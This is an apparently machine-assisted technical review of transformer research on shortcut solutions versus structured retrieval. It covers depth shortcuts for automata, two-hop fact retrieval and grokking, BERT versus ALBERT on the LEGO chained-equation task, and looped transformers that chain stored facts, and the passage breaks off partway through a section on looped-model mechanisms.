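# Transformer architectures designed to avoid shortcut solutions and favour structured retrieval

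## What shortcut solutions and structured retrieval are

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts an output, usually the next symbol. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions fit a set of examples. Many rules can fit the same examples, so a high training score is not enough to determine which rule the network has learned.

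A shortcut solution is a learned rule that fits the training distribution but fails when the incidental pattern it relies on changes. Structured retrieval means finding the needed item by its key, its role or its place in a chain, and then using it in a step that also works for new items. For example, a network could answer "Who was the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" by storing the whole question with its answer, Yoko Ono. It could also look up the performer, John Lennon, and then Lennon's spouse. Both methods give the right answer here, but only the two lookups work for a song that never appeared in a question of this form. Researchers call the intermediate answer, here John Lennon, the bridge entity.

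Several lines of research redesign the transformer so that training arrives at reusable lookups more often.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its result to them, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed.

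A layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at position i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each with its own learned matrix. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets how much of the value at j reaches i:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ), and outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. Attention works as a lookup when nearly all the weight falls on one position, and computes an average when the weight is spread evenly. The second component, the feed-forward layer, is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately.

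A transformer's depth is its number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once, but the layers run in order, so depth limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. In a standard transformer, each layer also has its own weights, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If a result first appears in a late layer, the model can't use it in that pass to look up a fact stored in an early layer.

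### Two meanings of "shortcut"

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" to mean reliance on an incidental cue. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training images: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data marked shape as the intended rule. Similarly, a network trained on photographs may recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach.

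*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a different sense, to mean a shallow parallel computation that replaces a step-by-step one. On a web page about the paper, Liu and colleagues (2023) stress that this kind of shortcut is desirable because it needs less sequential computation. It can be called a "depth shortcut".

An automaton has a fixed set of states Q, and at each step it reads an input σₜ and moves to a new state by a fixed rule, qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ). For example, the parity automaton changes state only when the input is 1. A step-by-step solution applies the rule once per input, while a depth shortcut counts all the ones and checks whether the total is odd. In principle, a single transformer layer can do this, because attention spread evenly over the inputs computes the sum (as an average) and the feed-forward layer turns it into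 "odd" or "even".

Formally, a depth shortcut is a family of networks, one for each input length T, that reproduces the automaton's states exactly while its depth grows more slowly than T. Liu and colleagues also want the width to stay polynomial in T, since otherwise a gigantic lookup table would qualify. They proved four results about depth:

- Every automaton has a depth shortcut whose depth grows with log T. State updates are functions, and composing functions is associative, so a network can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. About ten rounds cover 1,024 updates.
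- "Solvable" automata, a class from group theory, need a depth that depends on the number of states but not on T. They break down into counters and resettable memory cells, and one layer can simulate either.
- A walker on a line with a wall at each end needs only two layers, however long the line or the sequence of moves. The trick is to find the last time the walker touched a wall.
- Non-solvable automata have no constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, turn out to be equal, which complexity theorists doubt. Tracking the order of five objects through an unlimited series of rearrangements is a problem of this kind.

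Transformers can learn depth shortcuts through training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs passed 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution.

### Why an exact shortcut can be brittle

A depth shortcut that is exact at every length is a good solution, but a network trained on finite data may learn only part of it. In the parity example, the feed-forward layer has to learn which totals are odd, and it learns this only for totals that appear in training. Liu and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 40 random bits, where the total clusters around 20. Fewer than one such sequence in a million contains 35 or more ones. Accuracy dropped when they tested sequences of the same length with unusual totals.

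Accuracy dropped for small totals as well, even though every training sequence begins with a small total. They suspect that the network had also learned the correlation between a token's position and the count so far. Randomly shifting the position information during training improved accuracy on small totals, which fits that explanation.

Longer inputs make the problem worse. A sequence of 80 random bits contains about 40 ones, a total that a 40-bit training sequence reaches only if every bit is a one. Accuracy fell sharply beyond the training length. The method is a shortcut in both senses. It is a depth shortcut, and it relies on an incidental pattern, the range of totals in the training data. An LSTM, an older network that updates a state one input at a time, kept perfect accuracy in the same tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state in turn with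 a bias towards recent tokens, but it lost the speed of parallel computation. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, apply the term "shortcut" to a network with the same accuracy profile, perfect at its training length and near chance beyond it.

Whether a solution is a shortcut solution depends on how it performs when the inputs change, not on how many steps it takes. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, typically of 16 different whole numbers. Every network reached perfect accuracy, but the networks learned one of two algorithms depending on their random starting weights. Some sorted with the first attention layer alone and failed on longer lists. Others used both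 attention layers and sorted longer lists almost perfectly. Part of the explanation is again what the training data covered. Numbers tend to be far apart in a short random list and closer together in a longer one, so a network can score perfectly on short lists without being able to sort consecutive integers. The networks that used one attention layer could not sort consecutive integers. On a related task, however, finding the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one attention layer generalised better.

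### Memorising questions or retrieving facts

Two-step questions allow a cleaner comparison because the strategies differ so much in how many things they must store. Suppose a data set has 1,000 entities and 10 relations, and each relation maps each entity to exactly one entity. That makes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 facts. A two-step question consists of a starting entity, a first relation and a second relation, so there are 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 questions.

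A network that memorises the questions needs 100,000 entries, while one that stores each fact once and applies the same lookup twice needs 10,000. Each entry picks one entity out of 1,000, which takes about 10 bits, so the totals are roughly a million bits and 100,000 bits. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) sets out this argument in general form and adds an intermediate strategy that takes 20,000 entries. The network stores the facts twice, once in its lower layers for the first step and again in its upper layers for the second. This strategy suits a standard transformer because the layers with the first copy of the facts have already run by the time the bridge entity emerges.

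The three strategies give the same answers on the training questions but different answers on held-out ones, even when every fact appears in training as a one-step question.

| Held-out two-step question | Memorised questions | Two copies of the facts | One reusable copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts appear in training two-step questions in the positions needed, but never together | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
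| At least one fact never appears in the position needed, only as a one-step question or in the other position | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Both rows test systematic generalisation, the correct combination of known parts that training never combined. The second row is much the harder test.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, ran both tests on an eight-layer transformer. The facts covered 2,000 entities with 20 relations each, and 5% of the facts appeared in training only on their own. Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when the network could answer at most 9.2% of the easier held-out questions. Around 50 times as much training brought that figure close to 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. Accuracy on questions about the facts that had appeared only on their own was still zero after two million steps, which is the pattern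 two copies would produce.

Johnston and colleagues reached the same result with invented profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. They removed entities, relations and entity-relation pairs from particular positions in the two-step questions. Models that answered without writing out the bridge entity could answer a question they had not seen before, but failed whenever one of its components had never appeared in that position. The amount of information in the models also best matched two copies, assuming that a transformer stores about 2 bits per parameter. This evidence is weaker because their own one-step measurements were closer to 1.6 bits.

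A transformer that relies on two copies of its facts therefore falls between a shortcut solution and structured retrieval. It finds the bridge entity by its key, but its second step works only for facts that training has placed in the upper layers. This weakness is specific to chains. When Wang and colleagues asked which of two entities had the larger value of some attribute, such as age, the same kind of transformer generalised to facts it had seen only on their own, because it could fetch both values in parallel from the same layers and so needed only one copy of each fact.

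### How architecture can act

Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the score that training minimises) and the optimisation procedure. More varied data, as well as a different architecture, can change which solution a model reaches.

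An architecture can go as far as making a solution impossible to express. This can remove a shortcut, as when a convolutional network could not have used the location rule for stars and moons because it applies the same filter everywhere in an image. It can also remove the solution that a designer wants. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) starts from the result that a fixed-depth transformer cannot track rearrangements of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. Johnston and colleagues likewise believe that a network cannot reuse a single copy of its facts without recurrence, which is a large part of the case for sharing weights across layers.

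A solution that an architecture can express may still be hard to learn. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that proving that a solution can be constructed does not show that training will reach it. For example, one layer is enough in theory to compute parity, but the one-layer networks that Liu and colleagues trained often scored badly. In the sorting experiments, the same architecture could implement either algorithm, and the scale of each layer's initial weights could steer training towards one or the other.

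Architecture can also make one solution require more storage than another. Wang and colleagues use this difference to explain grokking. Memorising is quick to learn, but the model must store every training question as well as the facts, while the lookup solution needs at most two copies of the facts. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less in the long run, and stronger weight decay did speed up the change from memorising to lookup.

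However, models do not always learn the solution that needs less capacity. In one of Johnston and colleagues' experiments, with only four relations per person, very small models filled their capacity with memorised two-step answers and stayed that way. Learning the facts would have improved their final score, but they would have had to get worse at the memorised questions first.

### What different kinds of evidence show

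Ordinary test accuracy is measured on new examples from the training distribution, so it can rule out plain memorisation of the training examples. It doesn't show whether a model relies on shape or location when the two always go together. It can also hide the difference between storing one copy of the facts and storing two, because questions held out at random mostly belong to the easier row of the table.

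An out-of-distribution test changes the inputs in a known way. Geirhos and colleagues say such a test should have a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Even a test that meets these criteria rules out only the shortcuts that the shift disrupts. Moving the stars and moons exposes a rule based on their location, but their size must change to expose a rule that counts white pixels. Tests of length generalisation, which use problems with more items or steps than any in training, have a similar limit. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports large gains from recurrence beyond the training length, under suitable conditions, but accuracy close to chance on much longer sequences, which success at twice the training length would not have revealed.

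High accuracy on held-out questions does not show which mechanism a model uses, either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that a grokked model may not use the lookup pathway that researchers associate with grokking, and that this pathway can form without grokking.

Researchers therefore look inside the network. Attention patterns are the easiest part to inspect, but they are also easy to misread. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict balanced brackets, such as "[()]". The textbook method keeps a stack of the brackets still open, and earlier work had found attention patterns that resembled such a stack. Wen and colleagues trained networks that reached at least 97% accuracy but typically showed no such pattern. They also proved that the attention in a single layer can be nearly random while the network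 as a whole still works. A messy attention pattern is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a shortcut, and researchers who find a neat one still need to test further.

The logit lens passes an intermediate activation through the model's output layer to see which token it represents. If "John Lennon" appears halfway up the network, that suggests a two-step lookup. But *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions that the model may not use a state just because it is readable. Wang and colleagues found that the bridge entity was readable in a middle layer from the start of grokking, when its influence on the answer was still very weak. The order can also look wrong in large language models, where *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that the final answer often becomes readable as early as the bridge entity, or earlier. Reading methods can also miss real differences between models. Johnston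 and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that try to extract the bridge entity from activations, but the probes did not separate their generalising models from their memorising ones.

Causal interventions test use more directly. A researcher changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as it should under the proposed mechanism. Wang and colleagues recorded the network's activations on a normal question, and again after replacing one token so that the answer changed. They then reran the original question with a single activation swapped in from the altered run. They measured that activation's influence as the share of cases in which the prediction changed, and for the bridge entity it grew strongly during grokking. Gatmiry and colleagues removed the entire second attention layer from their sorting networks. Accuracy on whole lists either stayed the same or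 fell to about zero, which showed them that there were two algorithms.

Interventions can also mislead, because the altered activation may be one the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from zero and therefore outside the disc. Such an activation can switch on pathways that are dormant in normal use, and the output may then appear to confirm a false hypothesis. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, although they stress that many are harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability research, adds that swapping activations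 usually relies on the assumption that the chosen components carry the whole effect. The case for a mechanism is much stronger when an intervention supports it and the network also passes an out-of-distribution test that the mechanism predicts it will pass.

### Why budgets have to match

Comparing two architectures is also difficult because a new design often comes with more parameters, more computation or more careful tuning. A matched-budget comparison holds at least one of parameters, training data or computation equal. Capacity can affect which solution a network learns, as with the small models that got stuck memorising, so a larger rival might avoid getting stuck for reasons unrelated to its structure. Differences in tuning can also mislead. Johnston and colleagues got less consistent results from 12-layer models than from 4-layer ones, but they had tuned the training settings only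 for the 4-layer models, and they name this as a possible cause. The number of runs should match too, because the best of 20 attempts will make an unstable design look better than it is.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* compares several ways of dividing eight layers between an encoder and a recurrent decoder. On sequences of 256 swaps, eight times the training length, accuracy rose from chance with one decoder layer to 97% with four. Extra layers cannot explain the gain, because the total was always eight. But the recurrent path runs through the decoder again for every token, so the four-layer decoder performs four times as many sequential steps as the one-layer decoder.

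## Sharing weights across layers: BERT and ALBERT on chained equations

A transformer whose layers all share one set of weights doesn't have to learn the same lookup separately in each layer. Google's language models BERT (2018) and ALBERT (2019) are convenient for testing this because they are nearly the same network, except that ALBERT's layers share their weights. Researchers have compared the two on a small puzzle in which each value depends on the one before it.

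### The LEGO task

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, introduced the puzzle, whose name stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. An input is a list of clauses, each of which defines one variable. In the basic version every variable equals 1 or −1, as in this example:

d = −c; b = −a; c = +b; a = +1

The clauses are shuffled, so the model has to work out their order. Only a has a known value at the start, a = 1. The clause b = −a then gives b = −1, and the remaining clauses give c = −1 and d = 1. The model has to output the value of every variable.

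Each step requires two operations, which Zhang and colleagues call association and manipulation. To resolve b, the model must connect the a in "b = −a" with the a in "a = +1", wherever that clause appears (association), and then apply the minus sign (manipulation). Together they are a small example of structured retrieval. Researchers can also set the exact length of the chain. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) later used LEGO in a theoretical study of models that write out their steps.

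### One set of weights or twelve

BERT's base version has 12 layers, each with its own weights. ALBERT's also has 12 layers, but they all share the same weights, which makes it a looped transformer with 12 passes. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) designed ALBERT to save memory and speed up training, and it has 12 million parameters compared with BERT's 108 million. Most of the reduction comes from sharing weights across layers, and about 19 million comes from storing a shorter vector for each vocabulary item, 128 numbers instead of 768. The two models have the same width and depth, so a comparison between them matches the number of sequential steps but not the number of parameters.

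Suppose that each layer carries values one clause further along the chain. BERT would have to learn this step separately in each layer, and if training never scores the seventh variable, nothing trains the seventh layer to perform it. ALBERT repeats the same layer a set number of times, like a "for loop" in code, so its seventh pass uses weights that training has already fitted for the first six.

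BERT and ALBERT are encoders, which read the whole input at once, whereas most current language models generate text from left to right. The LEGO results come from this older design and synthetic data, so they may not carry over to newer models trained on ordinary text.

### Longer chains

Zhang and colleagues trained both models from random starting weights on inputs of 12 clauses. In training they scored only the first six variables in the chain. At test time they scored all 12, and guessing would get 50% right. Every input had the same number of tokens, so neither model could fail just because positions were unfamiliar.

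Both models learned the six training variables. BERT did only somewhat better than guessing on the seventh, while ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and still above chance on the ninth. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, but ALBERT generalised further than BERT in all three runs shown.

Some of their observations fit the idea of a loop. ALBERT's accuracy on the seventh variable rose as soon as the model had learned the first six, whereas BERT's rose gradually afterwards. They also trained a probe on each layer to read out the variables' values, which became readable at a steadier rate across layers in ALBERT than in BERT. A true loop should still work with extra passes, so they next trained ALBERT with a random number of passes, between 6 and 12. It then generalised to longer chains.

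Other results in the same study are harder to explain by a loop that resolves one clause per layer. After training on the first 14 variables, 12-layer models, especially pretrained BERT, generalised well on 20-clause chains, although such a loop could resolve only 12 clauses. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models had found a more compact method. Merging neighbouring steps in pairs, as in the depth shortcuts that Liu and colleagues describe, would need fewer layers. *Beyond the Training Horizon* also finds that looped transformers can solve longer chains without consistently representing every intermediate value, so ALBERT's longer reach doesn't prove that it runs a loop.

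Pretraining also helped with longer chains. A BERT first trained on ordinary text generalised much further than one that started from random weights. Zhang and colleagues traced this advantage to the attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention pattern within a layer. Some heads in the pretrained model already linked identical tokens, which association needs, and others linked neighbouring tokens, which manipulation needs. To test this explanation, they took a BERT with random weights and trained two heads in each layer to produce these patterns on random tokens. This network gained much of the same advantage on LEGO without ever seeing real text.

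They then built the patterns into the architecture. In the better of their two designs, some heads always attend to identical tokens, convolutions handle neighbouring tokens, and a few ordinary heads remain. Pretrained on ordinary text, this model reached a slightly lower loss than BERT (1.47 against 1.49) with less computation. This shows that a fixed lookup by token identity need not harm a language model, but they did not test whether it helps with longer chains.

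### Counting minus signs

When Zhang and colleagues scored all 12 variables in training, both models learned the last variable in the chain before almost all the others, although a method that follows the chain would reach it last. There is an easier way to find its value. The last variable is the only one that appears once in the input rather than twice, and it equals 1 if the total number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. The example above has two minus signs, so d = 1.

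Counting minus signs is a shortcut solution that stops working if the input contains a second chain or a repeated clause. The evidence that the models count minus signs is indirect, since it comes from the order in which they learned the variables.

To measure the harm, the researchers compared models scored during training on the first five variables and the last one with models scored on the first five alone. The models given the extra answer had strictly more information but generalised worse to the variables in between. This happened in ALBERT as well as BERT, so sharing weights did not protect ALBERT from the shortcut. Pretraining seemed to help, as pretrained versions of both models showed no early jump in accuracy on the last variable. The randomly initialised models also stopped relying on the shortcut when they were scored on every variable during training. Their accuracy on the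 last variable fell, then rose again along with accuracy on the others.

### Controlling for the number of parameters

ALBERT has about a ninth of BERT's parameters, and a smaller network might generalise better simply because it can memorise less. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a "thin BERT" with separate weights in each layer but vectors of only 96 numbers, giving it about as many parameters as ALBERT. It failed even on the variables it had trained on, with accuracy on the third variable in the chain still near 50% after 200 passes through the training data.

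The result shows that having few parameters isn't enough to make BERT do as well as ALBERT. But the control is crude. With 12 heads per layer, each head in the thin model has only 8 dimensions instead of 64, and a network that can't learn the task at all provides little evidence about how separate weights affect generalisation.

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a finer comparison on a related task. Their networks read a sequence of rearrangements and output the combined rearrangement at each position. All the networks had 12 layers, which used between 1 and 12 distinct sets of weights. In one series they kept the width constant, so the number of parameters grew with the number of sets, and in the other they narrowed the network to keep the number of parameters equal. The table gives mean accuracy over three seeds on sequences of 64 rearrangements,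 which test length generalisation.

| Task and budget | 1 set (fully shared) | 2 sets | 3 sets | 12 sets (fully separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects, equal width | 21% | 27% | 30% | 26% |
| Four objects, equal parameters | 21% | 28% | 27% | 15% |
| Five objects, equal width | 10% | 23% | 17% | 15% |
| Five objects, equal parameters | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

With equal parameter counts, fully separate weights did worse than full sharing on both tasks, and networks with three or more sets of weights did not learn the five-object task. This is evidence that sharing helps for reasons beyond reducing the parameter count. But two sets of weights did better than one in every row. The equal-width rows are closer to the comparison between BERT and ALBERT, and there the fully separate network scored slightly higher than the fully shared one, the reverse of the result on LEGO. All the accuracies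 are also low. How much sharing helps seems to depend on the task and on whether the experimenters hold parameter count or width fixed.

### Three tasks in a row

Redman and colleagues asked whether a procedure a model learns on one task carries over to the next. They used a version of LEGO built on the six symmetries of a triangle: leaving it alone, two rotations and three reflections. In the 2022 study, no model had generalised to more than one extra variable on this version. Redman and colleagues made it easier by training on four clauses and testing on six, and by allowing only two values in each task.

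In the first task, every variable has the value "spin" or "mirror". The operation "val" leaves a value unchanged and "reflect" swaps it for the other. Take this chain, shown here in order although the models received it shuffled:

a = spin; b = a ∘ val; c = b ∘ reflect; d = c ∘ reflect

The answers are spin, spin, mirror and spin. The second and third tasks have the same structure but use different values and operations. Each model started from random weights and trained for 100 passes through the first task's 60,000 examples, then on the second and third tasks in turn, without seeing earlier data again. The researchers repeated this with four random seeds.

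After training on the first task, the full 12-layer versions of both models reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable. On the fifth and sixth, BERT stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, while ALBERT generalised. ALBERT also learned the later tasks faster and more accurately, which suggests it reused something from the first. BERT gained less from its earlier training, and one of its four seeds never learned even the fourth variable on the new tasks.

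Redman and colleagues also varied the number of layers and heads. BERT could learn chains of four clauses with only two layers if it had enough heads, so it can't have been resolving one clause per layer. ALBERT needed at least four layers for the fourth variable and at least six for nearly perfect accuracy on the fifth. These thresholds are consistent with a loop, which would need more passes for longer chains. No smaller BERT generalised as well as the full ALBERT. The researchers take this as further evidence that parameter count doesn't explain ALBERT's advantage, although even a two-layer BERT has two sets of layer weights, while ALBERT has one.

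### Attention to the preceding clause

To see what the models had learned, Redman and colleagues examined small versions with six layers and one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, the tokens of each clause attended mostly to the previous clause in the chain. This pattern was clearest in the later layers and grew stronger after training on the second task. In BERT, the pattern was weaker and faded in the later layers, where attention from every clause converged on a single token in the first clause.

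They interpret ALBERT's pattern as a sign of a for loop, which would update each variable from the one before, and BERT's as a sign of a shortcut. The first interpretation fits ALBERT's accuracy on longer chains. The second is less certain, because the first clause contains the starting value that every later answer depends on, so attending to it is not a mistake in itself. BERT's attention to this token may also have little effect on its output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that many transformers, including BERT, put very high attention on tokens that carry little information. One explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must distribute its attention even when no token is relevant. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of a pretrained BERT went to a separator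 token, and that changing the amount of attention to this token barely affected the output. BERT's focus on one token in LEGO could be the same effect, although Redman and colleagues trained their models only on LEGO.

The evidence from attention is correlational. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that further work is needed to show causally that ALBERT's attention carries out a for loop. Researchers have since run causal interventions on other looped transformers, but those results don't establish what ALBERT learned on LEGO.

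A transformer with separate weights in each layer can still learn to follow a chain. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained an ordinary 12-layer transformer on short programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", mixed with irrelevant assignments. The model had to report the value of one variable, up to four steps from its number. At first it learned to answer with a number from the first or second line, which gave 56% accuracy. With more training, its accuracy on new programs passed 99.9%.

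Wu and colleagues then changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the altered program into the original run. The model's answer changed to match, and the locations where copying had this effect showed the value moving along the chain through successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so even this network reused some of its components. The network still used the early shortcut for programs whose answer was on the first line. All the test chains had lengths that also appeared in training, so the experiment does not show that the network could follow longer ones.

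### Forgetting and combining tasks

ALBERT was no better than BERT at remembering old tasks. When Redman and colleagues trained either model on a new task, its accuracy on the previous one fell to nearly zero. That is worse than guessing between the two correct options, presumably because the model had switched to the new task's values. Mixing as little as 1% of the old training data, or about 600 examples, into the new task almost eliminated the forgetting in the six-layer versions of both models, and they still learned new tasks quickly.

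Sharing weights helped ALBERT extend a chain within one task, but not combine tasks it had learned separately. To test combination, the researchers designed a new set of tasks that shared one value, so that a chain could pass from one task into another. They trained the six-layer models on each task separately, then tested them on the "full" task, which includes chains that cross between tasks. On the fifth variable, one step beyond the training length, ALBERT scored about 35% without replaying old examples, a little above chance. Replay raised this to nearly 60%, compared with 85% for an ALBERT trained directly on the full task. BERT showed a similar shortfall.

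Redman and colleagues then combined earlier tasks with each new one in the training data, so that chains crossed between them. ALBERT now did about as well as when it trained on the full task from the start. But the last stage of this training was the full task, so the result does not show that ALBERT can combine separately learned tasks by itself. BERT went through the same final stage but still did worse than a BERT trained only on the full task. The researchers conclude that BERT had learned a shortcut early in training that later data could not undo.

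## Looped transformers that chain stored facts

The LEGO puzzle that separated ALBERT from BERT provides every necessary fact in the input, but to answer "Who was the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to retrieve the facts from its own weights. A looped transformer applies the same weights repeatedly, so after finding the bridge entity (John Lennon), it could look up the second fact in the same place as the first. Researchers have tested whether training leads to this solution and how far it extends to longer chains.

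### The loop equation

Let e stand for the vectors of the input tokens and B for a block of L layers. In the simplest design, the block's output becomes its next input:

h₀ = e, hᵣ₊₁ = B(hᵣ).

After R loops, the output layer turns the result into a prediction. The model has run as many layers as an ordinary transformer of depth L × R but stores only L layers of weights. For example, four layers looped twice have an "effective depth" of eight.

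Other designs re-inject the input, which means adding it to the current state before every loop:

h₀ = 0, hᵣ₊₁ = B(hᵣ + e).

The first loop again computes B(e). In each later loop, the block receives the original question along with its own intermediate results, so it doesn't have to preserve the question. In both designs, R can change after training because the weights don't depend on it.

### Why the second lookup can fail

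Wang and colleagues used causal interventions and the logit lens to trace how their eight-layer transformer answered two-step questions after grokking. The lower five layers retrieved the bridge entity from the starting entity and the first relation, and passed the second relation to the upper layers. The upper three layers then used the bridge entity and the second relation to retrieve the answer.

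This division explains the failure on facts that appeared in training only in isolation, since the upper layers had no copy of them. For example, if a model has stored the name of Lennon's spouse only in layer 3, it can no longer retrieve that fact when "John Lennon" emerges at layer 5.

When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of two-step training questions to the facts behind them, the model generalised sooner to new combinations of those facts. At 18 questions per fact, it reached 96.7% on these combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. But at every ratio, it scored zero on two-step questions about facts it had seen only on their own. Larger data sets with the same ratio did not help, nor did larger models. Wang and colleagues concluded that transformers need a way to share memory across layers, and suggested recurrence as one option.

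### Looping the same four layers

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested that suggestion on the same kind of data. Their 40,000 facts again covered 2,000 entities, with 200 relations, and a random 5% again appeared in training only as one-step questions. They built 273,600 two-step training questions from the other 38,000 facts. The hard test had nearly 2,000 two-step questions in which both facts came from the reserved 5%.

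The researchers trained a block of four layers with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops. With one loop, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed the hard test completely. Two loops were enough for it to generalise to the reserved facts, and more loops made it learn faster. The model needed about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops and 2,000 with four. The four-loop model also finished training sooner, although each of its training steps requires more computation.

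They compared the two-loop model with an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation. The eight-layer model's accuracy on the reserved facts stayed at zero however long they trained it. It has twice as many layers of weights as the looped model, and the four-layer model has the same number. The two baselines rule out extra parameters and extra depth as explanations for the looped model's success.

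The looped model went through three stages. It first memorised the training questions, within roughly 100 passes through the data. Much later it learned to answer questions that combined familiar facts in new ways. Its accuracy on the reserved facts began to rise only once it was almost perfect at those questions. The logit lens showed a matching change inside the two-loop model. In the first stage, the model answered training questions correctly although the bridge entity was not reliably readable. In the second stage, the bridge entity became readable, followed by the answer at a greater depth, but only for familiar facts. The same sequence appeared for reserved facts in the third stage, which the ordinary transformer never reached.

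Kohli and colleagues also ran a causal intervention. They corrupted the starting entity and the first relation, then restored the original activation at the first relation's position, one depth at a time, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. In the looped model, restoring any layer of the first loop had an effect, which fits with the second loop using the first loop's result. In the ordinary transformer, the bridge entity for reserved facts became readable only from about the seventh of its eight layers. The second lookup was therefore hindered both because the upper layers had no copy of the fact and because the first lookup finished too late to leave enough layers for another.

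It is less clear why training moves on from the easier solution. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, conjecture that looping changes the shape of the training loss, so the network keeps improving instead of settling in a flat region. In their toy experiment, a single attention layer looped three times first learned the predictable sequences, then improved from about 45% to 55% on the unpredictable ones. The same layer applied once stopped improving on the unpredictable sequences early in training. But the looped model also did about three times as much computation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights.

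### Longer chains from extra loops

To study longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations. They began training with single facts and two-step questions, and added the next chain length whenever the model reached 95% on held-out questions of the current length. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 steps, and one trained with eight loops learned up to 16. A third model, whose number of loops varied at random between two and eight during training, learned chains of more than 20 steps.

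This third model needed over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four steps, but very few more to reach 19 steps. After it had learned 20-step chains, as few as 50 updates on 21-step chains took it above 90% accuracy. It seems to have learned a reusable step early on and then applied it more times for longer chains.

When run for their usual number of loops, all the models struggled with chains longer than those in training. With extra loops, the six-loop model could follow chains of 17 steps and the eight-loop model 24. Part of that difference came from the longer chains the eight-loop model had trained on. When the researchers trained both on chains of up to 12 steps, the six-loop model reached 14 steps and the eight-loop model 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than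 looped models of the same effective depth, and did not generalise to longer ones.

These results depended on the model's initial weights. Kohli and colleagues set them so that each loop at first passed its input through unchanged, which keeps repeated loops stable. With standard random weights, five runs of a five-loop model varied widely. Some could follow longer chains with more loops, but one could not, and three got worse if they ran for too long.

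### Two mechanisms for following a chain

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan examined what looped models do as they follow a chain. They compared two designs, each with three shared layers, on chains that start from an entity e₀ and apply relations r₁, r₂ and so on. Training covered chains of up to 11 relations. The "MR-Loop" re-injects the input and runs one loop per input token. The "DR-Loop", which follows Kohli and colleagues, does not re-inject the input, and its number of loops doesn't depend on the length of the chain. The designs also differ in normalisation, masking and where the answer appears, so the comparison can't show which feature causes which behaviour.

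The MR-Loop keeps the current entity at a marker that ends the question. On each loop, attention from this marker moves to the next relation, and the model applies it: eₜ₊₁ = rₜ₊₁(eₜ). To test this account, the researchers replaced the state at the marker with the state from a different question. If this account is right, the model should next predict the result of applying the current relation to the other question's entity. It did so in 95.2% of cases at step 14, three steps beyond the longest training chain.

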